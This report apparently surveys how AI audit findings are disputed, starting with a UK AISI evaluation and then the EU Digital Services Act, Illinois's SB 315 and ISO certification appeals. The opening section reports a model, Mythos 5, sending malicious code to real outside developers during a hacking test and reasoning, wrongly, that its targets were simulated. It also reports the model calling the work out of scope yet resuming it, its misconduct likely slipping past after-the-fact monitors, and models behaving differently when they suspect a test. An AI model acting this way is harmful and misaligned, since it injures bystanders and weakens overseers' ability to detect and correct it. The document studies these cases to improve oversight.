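AISI also questioned the models directly. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued when the researchers let it resume the task. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models instead of six.

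The evidence for motivated reasoning comes mainly from the direction of Mythos 5's mistakes. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the view that the target was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was a bot, though many human developers use such files. A model that was only confused should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the target was simulated as an attack went on, although the replays rarely gave it new evidence for this.

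This fits Anthropic's idea of momentum fairly well, so the two explanations may describe the same thing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped a model complete its task, but say they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to test this.

### Why the newer models did better

AISI then tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges to find out whether the July run was a one-off. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Anthropic models did so far less often, with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

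Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that its successors improved, but they disagree about how to explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot tell whether it did, because the newer models were also more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

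Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation, but unlike AISI, it knows what it changed in training. The available evidence fits either explanation, or a mix of the two.

Models can also score low for different reasons. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory before the end in 153 of 200 runs.

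### What would count as a false positive

The dispute can be separated into three claims. The narrowest is that Mythos 5 acted against real people in July. Nobody contests this, and the developers who received the malicious code could confirm it. The faulty instructions may help explain the event, but they do not make the report a false positive.

The instructions do make a different set of runs harder to classify. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs whose instructions contained the mistake. In those seven, the model broke its written instructions by doing what the test's designers had intended. Because it could not have known about the mistake, an auditor could fairly report this as disobedience, but not as an attack on an unauthorised target. The audit plan should specify whether the written or the intended scope decides such cases.

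A broader claim is that Mythos 5 is disposed to behave as it did in July. This could have been a false positive if the behaviour had come entirely from some oddity of the test. The replays count against that, because the attack continued after AISI removed the misleading words from the summary. The 100 scenarios also count against it, because they specified an in-scope target and most of the other models rarely or never delivered an attack in them, so the scenarios did not force the result. But every scenario began with a record of failed attempts to solve a hacking challenge. The evidence therefore supports a disposition to target outsiders when stuck on such a task, and does not show much about other work.

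Neither organisation tested the broadest claim, that Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. However, Järviniemi and colleagues report from Anthropic's study of another Mythos 5 incident that a monitor reviewing the model's work afterwards would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. Safeguards against hacking also do little to stop a model from ignoring outsiders' interests in an unrelated task. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic as saying that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents.

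This evidence does not show that Mythos 5 routinely attacks strangers when customers use it, or that the problem exists only in AISI's test. Auditors should state which of the three claims they are making. Otherwise a developer can rebut the broadest claim and appear to have answered all of them.

### How far a replay can settle a dispute

A replay is more useful than running the test again because the two sides can change one disputed condition and keep the rest. If a developer blames a misleading sentence, the auditor can remove it and count the outcomes. Both sides can do this without putting anyone at risk. A replay requires the auditor to save the full record of the run and the developer to keep the old model available.

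AISI and Anthropic both relied on AI models to simulate the internet and classify the results. AISI used Opus 5 for both tasks, so one Anthropic model helped to evaluate others, and Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate responses. The two analyses could therefore share a mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not check all the classifications by hand, and that it had tested other models on a history that Mythos 5 created. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which could catch errors common to both analyses.

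The main weakness of replay is that a model may realise the situation is artificial and change its behaviour. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real life, while one that thinks someone is testing its ethics may behave better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs of the 100 scenarios that the responses to its commands were fabricated. AISI could not interpret its runs with confidence, so it left the model out of its main replay results.

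A developer can therefore dismiss any bad result by saying that its model knew the target was fake, and an auditor can dismiss any good one by saying that the model knew it was a test. The developer's argument is weaker, because models can also mistake real settings for simulations. In July, Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models made statements of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

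Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, that would rule out a true attack rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. But suppose, for illustration, that the model had suspected an alignment test in 60% of the runs and always behaved well when suspicious. Only the other 120 runs would be informative, and the upper limit would rise to about 2.5%. With suspicion in 95% of runs, only 15 would count, and the limit would be about 18%. An auditor reporting a clean replay should therefore say how many runs showed signs of suspicion, although a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

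Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), collects Anthropic's own figures for how often a model treated an audit as a test and let this influence a choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

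Restricting internet access during tests protects outsiders but may make this worse, because a model without a real internet connection has one more reason to suspect a simulation. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains the changes.

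## Audits required by law: the EU Digital Services Act and Illinois's SB 315

METR and Apollo Research examine developers that have agreed to let them in, but two laws make some audits mandatory. The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2023, and an Illinois law will require them for the largest AI developers from 2028. The European audits have already led to published disagreements between a company and its auditor.

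### How a European audit begins

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets its strictest rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, their providers must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers nearly all their duties under the Act, including how they handle complaints, run advertising and protect children. Many of these duties involve AI. For example, platforms must explain their recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, and assess whether they add to "systemic risks" such as harm to public health. Platforms already published data about themselves, but critics often doubted that it was reliable or complete, as Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting*.

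The platform chooses its auditor. According to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed rules, requires the two sides to sign an agreement that sets out:

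- every obligation the audit will cover
- who does what, and who signs the report
- how the auditor requests data, and from whom
- the start and end dates
- a procedure for resolving disputes that arise from the audit

The auditor attaches this agreement to its report and discloses any changes the two sides made to it during the audit. The report must also describe the methods, criteria and error thresholds the auditor set before starting, and any later changes to the methods. This is close to the advance registration that Brundage and colleagues want, except that the public sees the plan only afterwards.

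The platform may not use the contract to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. Before the work begins, it must describe its internal controls and hand over any risk analysis it has done. It must then give the auditor prompt access to all necessary data, testing environments, staff and premises. The rules contain no list of exclusions like the one that keeps METR from seeing Anthropic's model architecture.

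Platforms influence audits through their benchmarks, the standards they use to judge their own compliance, because auditors have to base their criteria on them. Google (2025) lists "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks" among its own responsibilities. Suppose a platform has a duty to handle complaints promptly and sets itself a limit of 30 days. An auditor finds that the platform takes 25 days but thinks the 30-day limit is too long. If the auditor accepts that the platform complies by the platform's own benchmark, the Commission's rules call for a passing grade with a remark about the benchmark. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the published benchmarks among the useful disclosures, since outsiders can at least see and criticise them.

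Auditors have also avoided setting standards themselves. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risks, but does not define the term. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, reports that at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment, but did not name a launch that had needed one.

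### What the auditor can conclude

The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

Each conclusion needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. A single negative conclusion makes the auditor's overall opinion of the platform's legal compliance negative. KPMG, one of the audit firms, compared the first reports and found that only Wikimedia's had no negative conclusions. Readers learn little from an overall opinion that nearly every platform fails, so they have to look at the separate conclusions. The rule also makes false positives more serious, because one wrong negative conclusion is enough to fail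 a platform that meets every obligation.

If the auditor can't reach reasonable assurance, it must explain the circumstances and the reasons. For example, the consultancy FTI, which audited X (formerly Twitter), could not verify that X had produced or kept the documents behind its risk assessments, so it gave no conclusion on that duty.

The rules also require the auditor to estimate its "audit risk", the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It must consider how likely the platform is to break the rule, how likely the platform's own controls are to miss the problem, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. Financial auditors often multiply such figures. If half of all platforms would break a certain rule, their controls miss 40% of the breaches, and the auditor misses 10% of what remains, then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%, of audits end with an undetected breach. The definition of audit risk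 also covers false positives, where the auditor accuses a platform that complied, but the method for estimating it covers only false negatives.

### From a finding to a published refusal

After a conclusion other than "positive", the Digital Services Act and the Commission's rules prescribe these steps:

1. The auditor recommends specific measures and a timeframe for them.
2. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the platform adopts an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do. If it refuses a recommendation, it has to justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken.
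3. The platform sends both reports to the Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it is established.
4. The platform publishes both reports within three months of receiving the audit report. It can remove confidential information and details that would endanger security or harm users, but the regulators get the complete versions with its reasons for the removals.

A platform can therefore legally reject its auditor's view, as long as it explains why. The Act sets no standard for how good the explanation has to be.

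### Recommendations that X refused

The best-documented disputes come from the platform X. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) covered X from August 2023 to August 2024, and X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed a month later. X accepted many of the recommendations. For instance, it fixed a contact page that made it hard for authorities to find the right form, and it agreed to publish the accuracy of its content moderation for each EU language. It rejected others, including some on its recommender systems, age checks and advertising.

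FTI gave X a negative conclusion on its systemic risk assessment because it had seen no evidence that X had done the work robustly. It wanted X to assess each recommender system separately, and also to assess "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy purely as a safeguard, while FTI, as Albert explains, thought it could also create risks.

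X replied that the Commission was already investigating the same duty, that the duty's scope was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X would therefore wait for the Commission's decision. It listed no alternative measures and did not argue that the assessment had been adequate. The Commission's investigation of that duty was still open in December 2025, more than a year later.

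FTI gave X's age checks a negative conclusion because X accepted whatever age users entered unless it saw evidence to the contrary. FTI recommended checking users against a trusted database and estimating their ages, with the industry standard IEEE 2089.1 as a guide. X replied that minors were a very small share of its users and that the Act requires only proportionate measures. It also pointed out that the Act does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, whereas the standard allows identity documents and biometric data.

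That last objection is strong, since an auditor shouldn't turn an optional standard into a legal duty. But FTI had also asked for better content filtering and more safety information for minors, and not all of this would require identity checks. X promised to adapt once the Commission issued guidelines. Under the guidelines, published in July 2025, asking users to declare their own age is not an adequate age check. This supports FTI's main finding, though the guidelines are not a ruling on X.

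The third dispute, which turned out worse for X, was over the public archive of advertisements that the Act requires. FTI graded X's archive "positive with comments". It found that people could search only one country at a time, and that the file they could download instead was becoming impractically large. X refused to make even the modest changes needed to fix these problems, again because of the Commission's investigation.

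On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the inadequate archive as one of three breaches, along with misleading paid "blue checkmarks" and obstacles to researchers' access to data. IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 90 working days to fix the archive and the access problems. X had warned that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's decision, and they did on the archive, where FTI was more lenient. FTI's passing grade was probably a false negative, although the Commission may have relied on defects that FTI did not examine.

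FTI also wanted X to have a repeatable process for spotting "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, in new products. X replied that the Act requires no such process, that X had one anyway, and that it would wait for the Commission's decision. The Commission then found that the checkmark deceives users, but that ruling on one feature does not establish whether platforms need a process for checking new ones.

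### Mistakes that a factual review might have caught

Some of X's objections were factual. FTI gave a negative conclusion partly because X's transparency report did not mention unfounded complaints. X replied that the information was in the section on suspensions in its November 2023 report. The two may have been looking at different editions, which checking the report would have settled. X still agreed to separate the figures in future. FTI also wrote about users who "manifestly and repeatedly share illegal content". X noted that the Act applies to users who repeatedly share *manifestly illegal* content, which is a narrower group.

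FTI also made a grading mistake that helped X. It could not verify whether X judged complaints about high-profile accounts by the same criteria as other complaints, and wrote that no evidence supported either a positive or a negative finding. Under the Commission's rules, it should have withheld a conclusion and explained why. Instead, it graded X's compliance "positive with comments", and X cited the positive grade as a reason not to change its process.

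X's auditor, FTI, gave it a negative conclusion because X did not check whether content reported as illegal in one EU country was also illegal in others. But FTI acknowledged that these checks would conflict with several other duties, and recommended that the Commission and the platforms urgently discuss the problem; X offered to take part. When an auditor can't describe a workable way to comply, the rule may be unclear, and the platform may receive a negative conclusion because of the lawmakers' mistake.

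The Commission's rules do not include a stage in which the platform comments on a draft of the audit report. The agreement between the platform and the auditor could add one. Otherwise, the platform's corrections come in a separate document after the auditor has finished, any mistakes stay in the published audit report, and the auditor has no formal opportunity to reply.

### Changing the auditor

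Albert reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits, and that only FTI gave any negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Contact Group, an industry group to which the three large firms belong, advised auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission was already investigating. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no conclusions on the systemic-risk duties.

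For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the group. BDO (2025) withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X. Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to do this. The sequence of events supports this claim but doesn't prove it, since the Act lets platforms change auditors and some other EU audit rules require rotation. Of the other 18 providers, only AliExpress changed auditors.

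Whatever X's motive, changing auditors did not work as an appeal, because BDO neither upheld nor rejected FTI's findings. FTI's conclusions for the first year remain on record, along with X's refusal.

The auditors say they stay silent because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. This is true of any audit during an official investigation, but an auditor with access to the platform's staff and systems may still have enough evidence of its own. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act allows auditors to withhold opinions on these grounds. The Commission had not formally addressed the question by December 2025, and until it does, the public will learn the least from auditors about the duties most likely to be breached.

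### Nobody rules between auditor and platform

The Digital Services Act doesn't create a body to decide whether a contested finding is right. The dispute procedure in the audit agreement covers disagreements about how the audit is carried out, such as late data or a missed deadline. A platform probably couldn't use it to overturn a conclusion, because the rules forbid platforms to interfere with conclusions. The European Commission's regulation requires each year's auditor to check whether the platform met its audit duties in the previous round. This check can reveal that a platform failed to answer a recommendation, but the new auditor doesn't have to decide whether the recommendation was correct.

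The Commission can investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover, and the platform can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the Commission doesn't have to respond to a particular refusal, and it judges whether the platform complied with the law, not the quality of the audit. A platform with a false finding against it may therefore never get a ruling. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, provides for appeals against the decisions of certification bodies.

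The European procedure documents disputes better than it settles them. Anyone can compare FTI's reasons with X's for each obligation, in a standard format. Readers of METR's reviews can make that comparison only when METR and Anthropic choose to publish their exchanges.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, formally the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Starting January 1, 2028, the law requires developers to hire a third-party auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

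Under SB 315, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but cannot make the payment depend on the results. The auditor must have technical experts in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, its business partner. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from several parties, including Anthropic.

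Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report on new models and on the risks of using models internally.

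The developer sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. An auditor can report that a developer ignored its own threshold, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible. The audit also does not test the model, so an auditor could find that a developer complied fully and still know little about what its models can do.

The developer has to give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets and security, it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or keeping copies. These restrictions make later disputes harder to resolve. If the developer later denies that a document said what the auditor read, an auditor without notes has only its memory and the published conclusion. The Act requires the developer to keep the full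 audit report until five years after it retires the model, but the audit provisions don't require anyone to preserve all the evidence behind it.

### What Illinois will publish, and who may object

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives the auditor no right to add a redaction statement like METR's.

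Illinois officials may also see less than the EU's regulators. The developer sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and if they ask for access, the Act again refers to the report "with redactions". But another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the officials' possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to have them sometimes. The attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit, for example. The Act does not clearly give officials a right to the full report before a lawsuit.

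The Act contains no procedure for the developer to reply to or contest a finding. The auditor must explain each deviation and its rationale in the report, so the developer's reasons should appear there, but in the auditor's words. The developer can publish a rebuttal on the same page, but the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable.

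SB 315 doesn't require developers to follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why they ignore them. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size. A negative audit report is not itself a violation, but it could help the attorney general decide what to investigate.

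### Other American laws

Among the states with similar laws, only Illinois requires independent audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither requires independent audits. California's separate laws on verification bodies and evaluators regulate the people who do such work but don't require developers to hire them.

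The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that the three state laws might be becoming a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal statute. When Pritzker signed the bill, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. The Illinois law will let developers comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the state designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules would have to include independent audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that required only transparency reports would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place, unless Congress separately overrode state law.

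### The two laws compared

| | Digital Services Act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A written agreement, attached to the published report | No agreement required; the report describes the method afterwards |
| Standard | The Act's duties, measured largely by the platform's benchmarks | The Act's duties, including following the developer's own framework |
| Answer to a finding | Published within three months, with reasons for any refusal | Optional |
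| Full report | Goes to the regulators | Stays with the developer, apart from any copy officials obtain |
| Final decision on compliance | The Commission, then the EU's courts | A state court, if the attorney general sues |

The European law is stronger on the audit plan because it requires an agreement that readers can check and forbids the platform from influencing the method. The Illinois law relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. If a developer accused an auditor of departing from best practice, there would be little to judge the accusation against. Neither law fully solves the problem of companies writing their own benchmarks, but European auditors can attach remarks to a weak benchmark, and the platform has to respond to any recommendation that follows.

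In the invented virology case, suppose the developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 30 of the 60 questions. The model scores 33 on the developer's own test. The developer releases it without the safeguards because its experts think seven of the credited answers are too vague to count. The auditor later reports a material deviation from the framework.

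In Illinois, the report would give the company's reason, and the company could post a longer defence. If the attorney general sued, a court would hear expert evidence about the seven answers. Otherwise, the finding would stay on the company's website, and the public might never see the answers, since the company could redact them for public safety. Under a law like the European one, the company would also have to state publicly why it rejected the recommendation and what it had done instead. The regulator would receive the disputed answers in full if the report included them, and could ask a virologist to mark them again but would not have to.

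## Who hears an appeal: certification bodies and two proposals for AI companies

Under the Digital Services Act and the Illinois law, a company can publicly dispute an auditor's finding, but nobody has to reconsider it. Firms that certify companies against international standards, however, have to offer them an appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates from one such firm, Schellman.

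### What the certificates cover

Both certificates are for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic's certificate covers its Claude models, their deployment and the supporting research, while OpenAI's covers the development and deployment of its models and products. Each company also has a statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that it applies. Neither statement is public, so outsiders can't see which controls Schellman checked.

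The certifier audits a company's processes, not its models' abilities. In the invented virology case, it would check that the developer has a procedure for assessing dangerous abilities and follows it, but it would not put the sixty questions to the model. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the audit also does not address whether staff understand the systems they build. A certificate does not show that a company obeys the law either. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers of management systems, notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. It also requires every audit report to state that the auditors examined only a sample of the available information.

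In July 2025 the standards body ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Under the final draft, these firms may not advise their certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the clients' internal audits. The standard supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose general rules on disputes still apply.

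### From an objection to an appeal

The Philippine accreditation body inspects certifiers with a checklist that restates those general rules as questions, the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021). A dispute goes through these stages:

1. Before the audit, the certifier discusses the scope and criteria with the client and names the auditors early enough for the client to object. If an objection is valid, the certifier changes the team.
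2. The auditors tie each nonconformity, or failure to meet a requirement, to a specific requirement and to evidence. They check with the client that the evidence is accurate.
3. If the client disagrees, the lead auditor tries to settle the matter. The auditors record whatever remains unresolved, refer it to the certifier and include it in their report.
4. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant, suspend or withdraw the certificate.
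5. If the client appeals, the certifier assigns people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision. They have to take earlier similar appeals into account, and the certifier may not penalise the client for appealing.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer did not assess the risks of a model it uses only internally. The developer replies that the certificate does not cover internal models. If the lead auditor disagrees, the report records the objection, and the person who decides on the certificate can accept the objection without an appeal. Schellman's *ISO Certification Services Processes*, which describes the firm's audits under other ISO standards, gives this person the power to reject the lead auditor's recommendation. The developer can get a second opinion at the decision stage and a third on appeal.

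METR and Anthropic chose to record their disagreement over the staff survey, whereas a certifier must record any disagreement in its report. But the rules don't require it to publish the report, so the public may see a certificate and never learn that the two sides disagreed.

A client may also find it harder to object if it receives the findings in writing only after the closing meeting. *Nonconformities during an audit* (2025), from the association of European accreditation bodies, confirms that auditors don't have to present written findings at that meeting, although the association considers doing so the most effective way to meet the rules. A client that has only heard a finding can dispute the general point but not the exact wording.

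### Appeals and complaints

*Complaints and Appeals Management for Certification Services* (2024), the policy of Bureau Veritas, another large certifier, quotes the standard definitions of "appeal" and "complaint". An appeal is a request that the certifier reconsider a decision, and it must come from the organisation the certifier assessed or the provider of the thing it assessed. A complaint is any other expression of dissatisfaction with the certifier's work that calls for a response, and anyone can make one.

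Under these definitions, a developer that loses its certificate over a mistaken finding can appeal, but a biologist who thinks the certifier missed a serious weakness at the developer can only complain. The certifier must investigate complaints about its own work, and someone not previously involved must make or approve the decision. The certifier may also audit the developer at short notice. But the biologist has no right to have the certificate reconsidered, so appeals can correct false positives, while correcting false negatives depends on how seriously the certifier takes complaints.

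Complaints can also stay private. The certifier agrees with the client and the complainant whether to publish the complaint's subject and outcome. Bureau Veritas needs permission from both to publish, except where secrecy could affect other people, as with a defect that could cause deaths. That exception should cover a complaint that a developer was mishandling a model able to help grow a virus, though Bureau Veritas would have to agree.

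### The EU AI Act

Article 44 of the EU's AI Act requires that decisions by notified bodies be open to appeal. Notified bodies are private certifiers that national authorities license to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. These systems are mainly AI components of products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices, and some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. A notified body must also give reasons when it restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate. The article does not specify who hears an appeal or whether the notified body's decision stands in the meantime.

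The Act, passed in 2024, originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules and August 2, 2027 for those covering AI in already regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Even after the rules apply, notified bodies will not certify general-purpose models themselves, such as Claude or GPT, so a frontier developer would need this appeal only for a high-risk product built on its model.

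### Testing whether staff understand their own work

The most detailed appeal procedure for frontier developers is part of Bodkin and colleagues' October 2026 proposal for a new kind of audit. They cite company reports that AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and worry that people are approving work they do not understand. In 2,135 open-source AI repositories, they measured how many comments human reviewers made per thousand lines of code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the rate fell by more than half for code with no detectable AI involvement, and to 36% of its early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line, but the data come from public projects, and nobody has published comparable figures from inside the leading companies.

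In a comprehension audit, outside auditors working within the company pick a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice. The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The staff can use software to find and display their work, but must answer without help from AI.

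Team members need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly and know the results well. The auditors don't expect them to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. They can divide the knowledge they need among themselves, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

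In one of the paper's fictional examples, a program runs many experiments and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team leader tells the auditors that the program ignores runs that end early. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the program could select an unfinished run. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, although it answered the questions about the overall design correctly.

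In the other example, an engineer discards an odd test result for a poor reason, but understands the analysis and admits the weakness when questioned. That team passes, because the audit is meant to find ignorance, not bad scientific judgement. Many appeals would probably depend on this distinction. A team could argue that the auditors mistook an error of judgement for a gap in knowledge, or that a nervous engineer misspoke. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language, which gives the team further grounds for appeal.

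### Contesting a failed comprehension audit

The staff who attended the meeting receive a draft report and have a fixed period to request corrections. The auditors respond and issue the final report. If the staff or their managers still disagree, they can appeal to an audit review board, which also supervises the auditors and checks that they all apply the same standard.

The board normally meets both sides and can order a new audit by a separate audit team, but Bodkin and colleagues strongly encourage it to decide mainly from the record of the original meeting. The audit assesses what the audited team understood when it approved the work, and a team that failed could study its code before a second audit. The virology dispute is different because the developer can preserve the model that the auditor tested. Testing the same model again with fresh questions could show whether the first result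 was right.

Because the board relies on the original meeting, the quality of the record is very important. The proposal calls for tamper-proof storage of the auditors' preparation, their agenda, the reports, and recordings, transcripts or minutes of the meeting. Minutes are the weakest record of the meeting because, if an auditor wrote them, the board would be judging the finding by the auditor's own account of what the staff said. A recording would let the board hear whether the answer was wrong or the question was unclear, so a company that adopts this design should insist on one.

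After the meeting, or after a failure to hold it, an audit is in one of six states:

| State | How the audit gets there | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team shows adequate understanding of everything examined | None; recommendations are optional |
| Conditional pass | The team has a gap in a noncritical area | A manager has to fix the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | The team lacks understanding of something important | The company pauses any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem |
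| Unable to assess | The meeting does not take place in time | The same pause as for a failure, until the meeting happens |
| Appeal pending | The team or its managers appeal | Existing restrictions stay |
| Remediation verified | The auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem | The restrictions end |

The "unable to assess" state prevents a team that expects to fail from avoiding a bad grade by postponing the meeting. If a unit fails repeatedly or in a critical system, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. A mistaken failing grade can therefore affect more than the work the auditors examined, since it could count towards a later suspension.

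### How many audits it takes

Auditors could examine only a small share of a company's work, so Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen audits would be needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of all contributions would fail, each audit has a 75% chance of missing the problem, and the chance that 17 audits all miss it is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. With 16 audits it is just over 1%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful if one overworked team produces most of them.

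The table also assumes that auditors never make mistakes. Suppose a company with no real problem held 17 audits a quarter, and auditors wrongly failed 5% of the teams that understand their work. The company would still see at least one failure in about 58% of quarters (1 − 0.95^17). Appeals are therefore a routine part of this design, and a company should not treat a single failure as evidence that understanding is breaking down everywhere.

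Nobody has piloted comprehension audits. The proposed pilot would last about three months and include 22 audits, with two full-time auditors, about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours. The auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, and one criterion for success is that they agree at least 90% of the time. High agreement would show that the grading rules are clear, although auditors who shared a misconception would also agree.

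The pilot would not require the company to restrict anything, so it would provide little evidence about appeals. A team has much less reason to challenge a failure that doesn't delay a release. Bodkin and colleagues also admit that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work well or that the audits don't detect the problem.

### Arbitration that does not delay the audit

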